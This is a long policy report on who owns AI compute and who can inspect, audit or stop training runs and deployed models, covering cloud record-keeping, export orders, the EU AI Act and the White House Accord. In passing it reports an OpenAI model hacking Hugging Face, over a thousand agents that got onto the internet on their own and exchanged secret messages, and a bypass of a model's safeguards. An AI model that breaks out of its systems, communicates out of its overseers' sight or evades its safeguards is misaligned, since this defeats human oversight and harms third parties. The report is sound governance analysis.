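| Genesis (Lux) | Probably the companies | A site, and some of the money | National laboratories and the companies |
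| JUPITER | EuroHPC JU | Almost everything | Researchers and some companies |

Subsidising access to private chips is faster than building a public supercomputer. India had about 17,300 chips installed less than a year after it first asked for bids, while JUPITER took 39 months. The NAIRR pilot opened within three months of a presidential order because its machines already existed.

Whether owning or renting chips costs less depends on how busy they are. JUPITER's cost of €0.40 per chip-hour would rise to about €1.80 if its chips were in use only 22% of the time, as India's are. Renting an H100 at India's unsubsidised price costs roughly €1.45 per hour. Owning becomes cheaper once the chips are in use more than about 28% of the time, which a well-run research centre should easily manage. India was probably right to rent while it didn't know how many people would apply. Its plan to buy five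 years in advance makes sense only if it expects many more applicants.

Governments that own chips and governments that subsidise access to private ones both depend on foreign chipmakers, but the latter also depend on the companies that own the chips. India's providers enrolled for 36 months, with a possible 12-month extension, so the first agreements expire in early 2028. If a company can then rent out an H100 for $2.74 an hour elsewhere, it has little reason to offer it for $1.70 again. An American company that donates credits has even less obligation to renew them. India has ordered its own machine for a government data centre in Delhi, but if its listed capacity of around 1.1 EFLOPS refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it would equal only about 1,100 H100s.

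Governments that subsidise access can still attach conditions. India took equity in Sarvam and asked for an open-source model, although its general rule lets applicants keep their intellectual property. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) proposes going further with vouchers that require users to release their models and data. For the NAIRR pilot's first call, NSF invited only research projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

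None of these programmes is known to require tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release. India's selection criteria cover privacy law and bias, and the mission's "safe and trusted AI" programme gets about 0.2% of the budget. But MeitY can pay developers in stages as they meet agreed milestones, so it could make passing a safety test one of those milestones without owning any chips. This requirement would work best on developers who can't afford to train without the subsidy, and they are the least likely to build the most dangerous models.

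## Who can inspect what runs on the chips

A government that pays for computing time can ask a developer what it is training, but it still has to check the answer. The owner of the chips can give only limited help with that check.

### What the machines reveal

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues studied cloud companies' privacy policies and interviewed several of the companies to find out what they record about customers.

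| Information | Does the cloud company usually have it? | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether a job looks like training | Partly, but the job probably runs slower |
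| How busy each chip and its memory are | Sometimes | The same, more precisely | Partly, but the job probably runs slower |
| Code, data and training settings | No | What the model is and what it learned from | The company normally can't look |

Billing records are more useful than they sound. Suppose a tenant rents 30,000 H100s for 96 days. In 16-bit arithmetic the chips can do at most

*30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 96 × 86,400 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations*

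so the landlord knows that the tenant could have trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶. It doesn't know that the tenant did, because the same chips could have trained twenty smaller models or answered customers' questions. A tenant with 5,000 H100s could do only about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, even in faster 8-bit arithmetic. Its bill alone shows that it stayed below the threshold on that cloud.

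A cloud company can look for patterns that distinguish training from other work. In 2024, a frontier training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. One program trained to recognise such patterns distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. However, Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied and that even a 5% error rate may be too high.

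Because large training runs are rare, most of the software's alarms can be false. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are large training runs and the software misjudges 5% of all jobs, it will flag nine or ten of the training runs along with about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms will be false. Newer training methods probably make detection harder, because a reasoning model generates huge numbers of practice answers during training, and that work looks like inference.

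A lab that owns its chips has all the information in the table, including the code and data, and decides how much to show an inspector. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used about 52% of the five leading labs' compute at the end of 2025. These three labs ran mostly on their own companies' chips, so about half of that compute had no separate cloud provider whose records an inspector could compare with the lab's.

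State owners can read their own clusters' logs, and public research centres learn each job's purpose from researchers' applications. But a state does not have to show any of this to outsiders, and China's industry ministry publishes totals rather than its monitoring records.

Outsiders who rely on public sources see much less. The dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled includes only about half of the machines used for the 25 largest known training runs. Even when they could locate a machine, they couldn't necessarily tell from its location who was using it, since many customers work remotely.

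### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use cloud companies much as they already use banks and airlines. A bank has to identify its customers, keep records and help to stop illegal payments. An airline has to check who its passengers are and sometimes refuse to let them board. Cloud companies would have four similar roles:

- As securers, they would protect data centres and model weights from thieves.
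- As record keepers, they would store information about who used how much compute.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and compare what customers say they are running with what the machines show.
- As enforcers, they would limit or withdraw chips from customers who break the rules.

Record keeping is the easiest role, since the companies already collect most of the data. Security is harder, because good ordinary precautions stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers working for a government.

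To verify what customers run, a cloud company would first list the clusters it offers that are large enough for frontier training. It would ask anyone renting one to declare its purpose, run automated checks on the jobs, and follow up when the results didn't match the declaration. Few customers rent on this scale, so the company could investigate each of them thoroughly, including who ultimately owns them.

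A customer could try to avoid the checks by dividing its work among several clouds. Slow connections between clouds make this difficult for a single big training run, but a lab like Anthropic could much more easily put different stages of a model's development on different clouds. The cloud companies would therefore need to report in a common format so that someone could add up each customer's total.

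The cloud companies' own financial interests are a bigger weakness. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, which also pays them billions for computing, so they have little reason to look for violations. Heim and colleagues say that governments should regulate the cloud companies too, and that a lab shouldn't escape the rules by classing its work as internal use. That would at least require Google or Meta to keep records, although an inspector would still have to rely on the company's own account.

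### The American rule that never arrived

The United States tried to make cloud companies do part of this inspection. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make them identify their foreign customers, mainly because hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, added a requirement that they report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

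The Commerce Department combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, find out who really owned the account, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to American customers using enough compute for frontier training, because a dangerous model could just as easily come from a domestic lab.

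The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reports about training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department still had authority to require the identity checks.

While it was in force, Biden's order also required the owner of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second to report the cluster's location and computing power to the government. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, so the order would have covered Colossus 1 but not a machine the size of JUPITER.

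California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required anyone operating a large cluster to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model and assess whether those customers planned to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The customer checks that came into force in November 2026 are part of export law and screen for Chinese ownership, so the government learns very little from them about what an American lab is training.

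### What the law asks of developers

Legislators have had more success with rules for the companies that develop models.

| Arrangement | Who has to act | What outsiders can get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, with extra duties generally above 10²⁵ operations | Documents, and access to test the model | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
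| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Published safety plans, incident reports, summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Agreements with testing institutes | Labs that choose to take part | Early access for government testers | Voluntary |
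| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | An outside auditor's assessment, which goes to a board committee | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

None of these puts a duty on the owner of the chips unless the owner also develops models.

The European law gives outsiders the most access. The European Commission can demand a developer's documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or further access, including to source code. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law calls the developer the "provider", which is also the usual term for a cloud company.

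Under the EU AI Act, developers calculate for themselves whether a model's training compute has crossed the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission could check the developer's figure against the cloud company's bills, but the act doesn't require the cloud company to send them.

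California's law gives the state no comparable right to test a model. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Customers and outside researchers can't examine these models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic made every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

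That protection may matter more than any record of chip use. In 2026 an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff members' security concerns months earlier. A cloud company might have noticed strange traffic during the attack, but only people inside OpenAI could have known about those concerns.

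### Testing by permission

Like Britain's AI Security Institute, other government testers need a lab's permission to examine a closed model before its release.

The White House has also begun to influence who gets access. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It justified the request on the grounds that the companies were American, not on who owned the chips.

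The American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. This makes CAISSI less independent of an administration that wants AI to develop quickly, though it doesn't show that anyone changed a test result.

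In August, the US administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It covers their hacking abilities (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). When the White House announced the framework, officials did not publish it or the measures they would use, or say when testing would start (Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News later found that it was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Unless they can read the framework, outsiders can't judge what passing a test means.

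### Auditors by the end of December

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for SpaceX, signed a White House Accord with President Trump. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an independent outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of these things or had previously promised to.

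The companies have promised to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a first board review by the end of January. But Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore keep its promise to hire auditors by signing a contract before the end of December.

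Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but the law sets standards for their work and makes them liable for some failures.

The auditors will mainly check the controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these are meant to monitor models' alignment and keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That is a sensible priority after the Hugging Face attack. The published commitments don't mention checking how much compute a company used or looking for undeclared training runs.

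Compute is harder to audit at some companies than others. Google, Meta and SpaceX each hold nearly all the records of their own compute. For OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the independent evidence is in Microsoft's and Amazon's billing systems. Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic can hand over their own copies of the records, but the accord doesn't require Microsoft or Amazon to confirm them.

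### Checking a claim about training compute

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argues that people shouldn't accept high-stakes results from AI purely on faith in institutions. For training compute, better evidence would have to show whether the declared training run produced the model and whether the developer carried out a bigger run somewhere else.

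Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to answer the first. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data and code it used between them. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each, and sees whether the weights come out the same. If a share *f* of the intervals is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

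*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

If 5% of the intervals in a training record are false, an inspector who repeats 60 randomly chosen intervals has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. If the run has 10,000 intervals, the inspector repeats less than 1% of the training.

In practice, chips round numbers slightly differently each time, so an honest repeat of a computation doesn't match the original exactly. The inspector has to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer may be able to cheat without exceeding it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) made progress on the equivalent problem for inference in *DiFR* by fixing the random choices a model makes as it writes, then comparing its output with that of a trusted copy. Within about 300 tokens, they could tell almost perfectly whether the model had been swapped for a more heavily compressed version.

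This could also help limit secret training runs, because if an inspector can confirm that most of a company's chips are serving customers as declared, fewer remain for training. But the method needs a trusted copy of the model, which a lab would be reluctant to give to an outsider, and it doesn't cover chips the company never declared.

Undeclared chips are especially hard to inspect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent ways for states to check each other's large-scale AI work without learning each other's secrets. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Several approaches used together would be hard to evade, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the technology.

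Ownership affects who has to agree to inspections of what runs on the chips. Attaching a monitoring device to a rented cluster requires the owner's permission and probably the tenant's. A lab with its own data centre can agree faster, or refuse on its own.

### Would inspection become surveillance?

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that governments shouldn't use chips as the main way to oversee AI at home. He is most critical of monitoring built into the chips. He accepts that it could catch malicious uses of openly published models, whose developers can't see what users do with them, but he objects that it would require a security weakness in every advanced chip and might let the government watch all AI computing. Chinese hackers have already got into American phone networks through systems that the law required for police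 wiretaps.

Ball also expects monitoring to push some users towards unmonitored hardware. People can run capable models on their own computers, and developers have trained modest models on chips in different places connected over the internet.

Ball also argues that chips are the wrong place to look for most risks. He wants developers to check their training data for hidden weaknesses, make models harder to manipulate, watch for illegal requests and let the government test for threats to national security. A record of chip-hours doesn't show whether they have done any of this. Compute thresholds also go out of date, and he notes that many failed to cover the first reasoning models. He would regulate the company rather than the individual model.

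Heim and colleagues had answered part of this a year earlier. Their scheme relies mostly on records that cloud companies already keep for billing and maintenance. It applies only to the largest customers, so it would not affect a start-up with 64 chips. It needs no access to code or data, though Heim and colleagues admit that detailed technical records could still reveal something about a customer's data. Baker and colleagues likewise accept that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

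The fear of an underground market is less convincing for frontier training, at least while such training needs large clusters that are hard to hide.

Ball is right about the poor fit, and Heim and colleagues don't really dispute it. They describe their scheme as an addition to rules for developers, not a replacement. A cloud company's records can't show whether a model is dangerous, but they can show that a lab rented enough chips for a training run it never declared, which an auditor who sees only the lab's own documents could miss.

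Ball proposes instead that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The White House Accord also uses private auditors, but it lacks both government supervision of them and the legal protection that would give companies a reason to satisfy them. Ball would also let the government ask for stronger security at data centres in return for faster building permits. This condition would apply to whoever builds the site, including a landlord with no AI lab of its own.

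## Who can stop a training run or a deployed model

An inspector who finds something alarming on a cluster still needs somebody to act on it. Engineers can stop a single training run in minutes and withdraw a deployed model within hours. No single authority can halt all large training, and arranging such a halt would probably take months or years.

### Stopping one training run

Software called a scheduler assigns the work of a training run to thousands of chips. An engineer stops the run by cancelling it in the scheduler, and the chips go idle within minutes. The lab then has to revoke the credentials that would let somebody restart the run, and secure the checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that developers save at regular intervals.

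Large training runs often stop by accident. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly eight a day. Its engineers could resume from a recent checkpoint, so stopping a run loses little work but is also easy to undo.

Even an instant shutdown is no use until somebody notices a problem, which can take much longer than stopping the chips. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had gotten onto the internet on their own and were exchanging secret messages. Sanders wants to ban the most powerful AI, so his office has a reason to make the incident sound as bad as possible.

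If a lab refuses to stop, the owner or operator of the chips can suspend its account and shut down the machines it rents. It can also disconnect the network, which stops training because the chips can no longer exchange results. Cutting the power also works, but it may stop other tenants' jobs in the same building. An electricity company has less influence over a site like Colossus, which has its own gas turbines and batteries.

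The owner also needs a legal right to do this. A suspension clause may let it act immediately if the lab has broken the contract. Without a breach, the owner may have to wait out a notice period, which is 90 days in SpaceX's leases.

### Withdrawing one deployed model

A developer withdraws a model by no longer sending customers' requests to it, first on its own service and then on every cloud that sells access. This works only for closed models, because nobody can recall published weights.

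In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in one evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the two models. Anthropic's other models kept running.

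Anthropic rented its compute from several companies but controlled the service itself, so the government needed to send only one letter, to Anthropic, and did not need the chips' owners to act.

### Halting all large training

A general halt would take many more steps. A government would have to define "large", perhaps with a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations, and list the clusters that could exceed it. It would then have to order each lab or chip owner to stop, and check that none was hiding a training run among its ordinary work for customers. Other countries would have to do the same. The United States has authority over the companies that own most of the world's compute, but Chinese companies had access to perhaps 14% of it in April 2026.

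Withholding new chips or licences is a much slower method, because installed chips keep working. If Colossus 2 never received another chip, its roughly 1.25 million H100e could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in

*10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 1.25 million) = 200,000 seconds*

or about 2.3 days. A ban on new chips would limit how much larger training runs could become, while owners used their existing chips for years. One American proposal takes this approach. The bill in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law.

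No compute owner is publicly known to have stopped a frontier lab's training run against the lab's wishes, so the times below are estimates based on contracts and on how quickly companies have acted in other cases.

| Who owns the chips | One training run | One deployed model | A general halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company using them for its own lab | Minutes, if management agrees | Hours, if management agrees | Days after a valid order, longer if the company sues |
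| Cloud company or neocloud renting to a lab | Minutes if the lab agrees; otherwise days with grounds for suspension, or months with a notice period | Hours for the lab; the owner can remove only the copies on its own chips | Days after a valid order, which could go to the lab or the owner |
| State or state-backed company | Hours, if the government wants it | Hours, for copies on its own sites | Hours to days on its own sites, but outsiders can't order it |
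| Public research centre | Minutes | Impossible if the developer has published the weights | Days, if the public funders agree |

### Three customers who lost their cloud services

Owners have cut off other kinds of customers, and three cases show what happened next.

| | Parler, 2021 | Nayara Energy, 2025 | Israeli military unit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Amazon | Microsoft | Microsoft |
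| Trigger | Violent posts and the Capitol riot | EU sanctions | A newspaper investigation |
| Speed | One to two days after notice | Within ten days of the sanctions | 50 days after publication |
| Legal challenge | Judge refused to restore service | Microsoft restored service just before a hearing | None reported |
| Workaround | A bare-bones website on a Russian-owned service | Email from an Indian provider | Moved its data elsewhere |

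Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, some of whom attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 9 January, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the company's account at the end of the next day because Parler could not control posts that encouraged violence. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 such posts, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

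Parler sued the next morning, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. The judge pointed to the next clause, which let Amazon suspend or end the service "immediately upon notice" if the customer was in breach. Parler had not denied the breach, so on 21 January the judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that by then Parler had only a basic web page on a Russian-owned service. A social network can survive on a few servers in this way, but a frontier lab would need hundreds of thousands of chips.

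Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. After the EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, the American company Microsoft cut off Nayara's services in India. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court and complained that it had lost access to its own data despite paying for its licences in full (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It used the Indian company Rediff for temporary email (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Microsoft restored everything just before the court was due to hear the case (Rediff, *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara*, 2025), so the court never had to decide whether European sanctions justified the cut-off in India. The lawsuit still seems to have helped Nayara.

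The Israeli case was much slower. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that a military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but the allegation was hard to check because the company had promised not to look at customers' content. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told staff that the company had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and emails, and credited the Guardian's sources with information it could not get itself. Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services on 25 September. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reported that employees and investors had been pressing the company to act.

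By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings. Sources told the Guardian that the unit had transferred up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud (CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*). Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented.

These cases show that a cloud company can cut off a customer within days, and that a court may allow it. But none of the three customers was a frontier lab that had promised to spend tens of billions of dollars with its supplier.

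### Saved weights and copies on other clouds

The Israeli transfer also shows why stopping the chips is not enough. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If the unit moved its 8,000 terabytes in a week, the same connection could have moved the model in about two and a half minutes. A full checkpoint is several times larger because it includes data needed to resume training, but moving it would still take only minutes.

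A lab that loses a cluster halfway through a run can continue from the last checkpoint if it has a copy elsewhere and finds enough chips. A developer that withdraws a model normally keeps the weights and can make it available again, as Anthropic did with Fable the day after the government lifted its order. To remove a model permanently, somebody would have to delete every copy, and an inspector could never be certain that none was left.

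Copies on several clouds also weaken each owner's switch. Customers could get Fable directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Amazon had removed it, the others could have continued to sell it. Suppose that three cloud companies each had an 80% chance of agreeing to remove a model, and decided independently. The chance that all three would agree is

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%*

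Anthropic could remove Claude from every cloud platform that offers it, so the developer is usually the best place to start when trying to stop a closed model. The cloud companies matter most if the developer refuses, or if thieves have taken the weights and are running them on rented chips.

### What governments can order

Insurance Journal (2026) called the June order officials' most significant intrusion yet into an AI company's operations. The Commerce Department did not publish its legal basis. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

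Export law covers model weights fairly clearly, but Fable's ordinary users sent questions to Anthropic's servers without ever receiving the weights. It is doubtful whether this counts as an export. The same gap in the law had let Chinese companies rent American chips abroad. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the government's legal theory still seems untested in court.

Officials justified the order by citing a method that Amazon had reportedly found for bypassing Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said it could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute, because the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence.

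S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told Congress that no review by other departments had taken place or was necessary. He also said that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for selected American organisations, and it lifted the controls four days later. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised closer co-operation in return, including early government access to new models. The order therefore affected future models as well as the two it withdrew.

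Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. The Commission needs evidence and may first hold talks with the company, so the process would probably take weeks or months. The power covers the European market and would not obviously let the Commission stop a training run in Texas.

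American emergency laws are poorly suited to stopping a training run or a deployed model. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so it applies more readily to a foreign customer renting compute than to an American lab. In a war or under the threat of one, the Communications Act lets a president close facilities for wire communication, but it's unclear whether a court would count a training cluster as one.

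The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, gives the president wide powers over industry. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the act lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, make companies accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities".

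A president might argue that this last power lets the government assign a lab's chips to other work, which would in effect stop a training run. But governments have hardly used it since the Korean War, and courts have recently been sceptical of claims to vast powers based on vague wording. At the time of the threat, the act had been extended only to September 2026, so any later use depends on Congress renewing it.

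Hegseth wanted to force Anthropic to provide its AI without limits. The government soon appeared to drop that threat and instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned federal agencies from using its products, according to Lawfare. Within four months, the same administration had gone from threatening to force the company to supply its AI to making it switch off two models, which shows that power over AI developers can be used to compel deployment as well as to stop it.

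The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, is the only one of these measures designed for a general halt. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main parts:

- Nobody could develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity.
- Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for safety and for reviewing models.
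- The agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution.

The summary gives no end date for the pause, so it could last until Congress funded and staffed the agency. It would apply to labs whether they own or rent their chips. It could not bind other countries, but it would commit the United States to seeking agreements with them.

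### Do fewer owners make AI easier to control?

If a few organisations own nearly all the large clusters, a government could in principle halt dangerous work by contacting a few people. Belfield (2024) relies on a similar idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, where he thinks international rules could focus on five to ten very large companies. He adds that only one to three companies work at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. But having fewer owners makes AI safer only if the clusters can be shut down from a few points of control, the owners are willing to shut them down, and somebody can compel an owner who isn't.

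A general halt is easier with fewer owners. If each of *n* owners independently agrees to stop with probability *p*, all of them stop with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* at 80%, that is 33% for five owners and 64% for two. But a general halt would also need the smaller owners to stop. The five largest owners held 71% of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, which left 5.8 million for everyone else, enough for more than 190 clusters of 30,000 H100s. Most of those chips are probably not in clusters that large, but some are.

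For a single training run, it helps to have more parties who can stop it. If each of *k* parties has a probability *p* of acting, the chance that at least one does is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If a lab, the cloud company that owns its chips, and a government each have an independent 50% chance of stopping a training run, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 87.5%, compared with 50% for the lab alone. When a cloud company's own lab uses its chips, the chip owner is no longer a separate check. Concentrated ownership can therefore make a single dangerous run harder to stop, although it can also make a general halt easier. The real benefit of extra parties is smaller than these figures suggest because their decisions are not independent. For example, a cloud company that owns shares in a lab shares the lab's incentives.

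Owners may also be unwilling to act. Amazon could suspend Parler at little cost, but would lose far more by suspending Anthropic. Amazon's researchers reportedly found the weakness in Fable, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had taken concerns about the model's safeguards to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. As far as anyone has reported, Amazon did not first remove Fable from its own cloud.

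Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if they could not make it safe, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause or delay models that outpaced its safeguards. But when officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, it refused, according to a Politico report cited by Bove. Anthropic may have been right that the evidence was weak. Still, a company that sincerely intends to stop a dangerous model may disagree with others about which models are dangerous.

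The June order is good evidence that the American government can compel a company. It is less reassuring about how the government will use that power, because officials acted through a private letter and published no standard for other companies to follow. Large companies can also influence the people meant to control them. Stan reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drafted the White House Accord, which his company then signed. If compute had fewer owners, each would probably have more of this influence, because the government would depend more on each one.

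Forcing a developer to stop is hardest when the state owns the compute. The state's leaders can stop a run quickly, but nobody above them can make them do it. Belfield recalls that the American government hid the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress and even from the vice-president. A state-owned AI project could be just as secret, and the officials meant to oversee it might also control it, as with G42 in the UAE.

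Garrido-Merchán describes a different approach, based on the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that several overlapping centres of authority often manage a complex shared resource better than one does. The comparison has limits, because a fishery can survive one person who breaks the rules, while one dangerous model might do enormous harm. But authority can overlap without hundreds of separate clusters. A small number of large clusters, each with several independent parties able to stop it, would be easier to control than clusters under a single owner or a large number of unsupervised clusters.

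### Private, national and allied projects

Belfield makes a similar proposal. He compares private frontier projects, a national American project, and a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and companies. The partnership would train frontier models at one shared cluster. He ranks the three on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
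| Legitimate: people accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: tests models thoroughly before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: unlikely to cause conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its controllers to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

He ranks private projects last for safety because competition, shareholders and limited cash push companies to release models quickly. A national project could protect its models best, but other states might fear it and respond by racing or threatening force. An allied project would need to explain its plans to several governments, which would make a reckless or secret decision less likely.

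These rankings are Belfield's judgements rather than measurements, and he says that experts disagree. The private and national columns each add up to 16, and the allied column adds up to 10, but these totals weight every property equally. Feasibility might matter more than the rest, because a project can't improve safety unless it starts.

The table has no row for the ability to stop a run, and the proposal is less clear about this than it first appears. Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions and mostly inform or consult its allies. The allies' main power would be to leave, which might still be a serious threat because the Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips.

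Belfield also describes chips that would start a large run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. This would give each ally a real veto over new runs, but engineers would first have to develop the mechanism and build it into future generations of chips. His plan would absorb the remaining frontier projects only in its fourth phase. Until then, governments that wanted a general halt would have to persuade the other frontier developers as well as the partnership.
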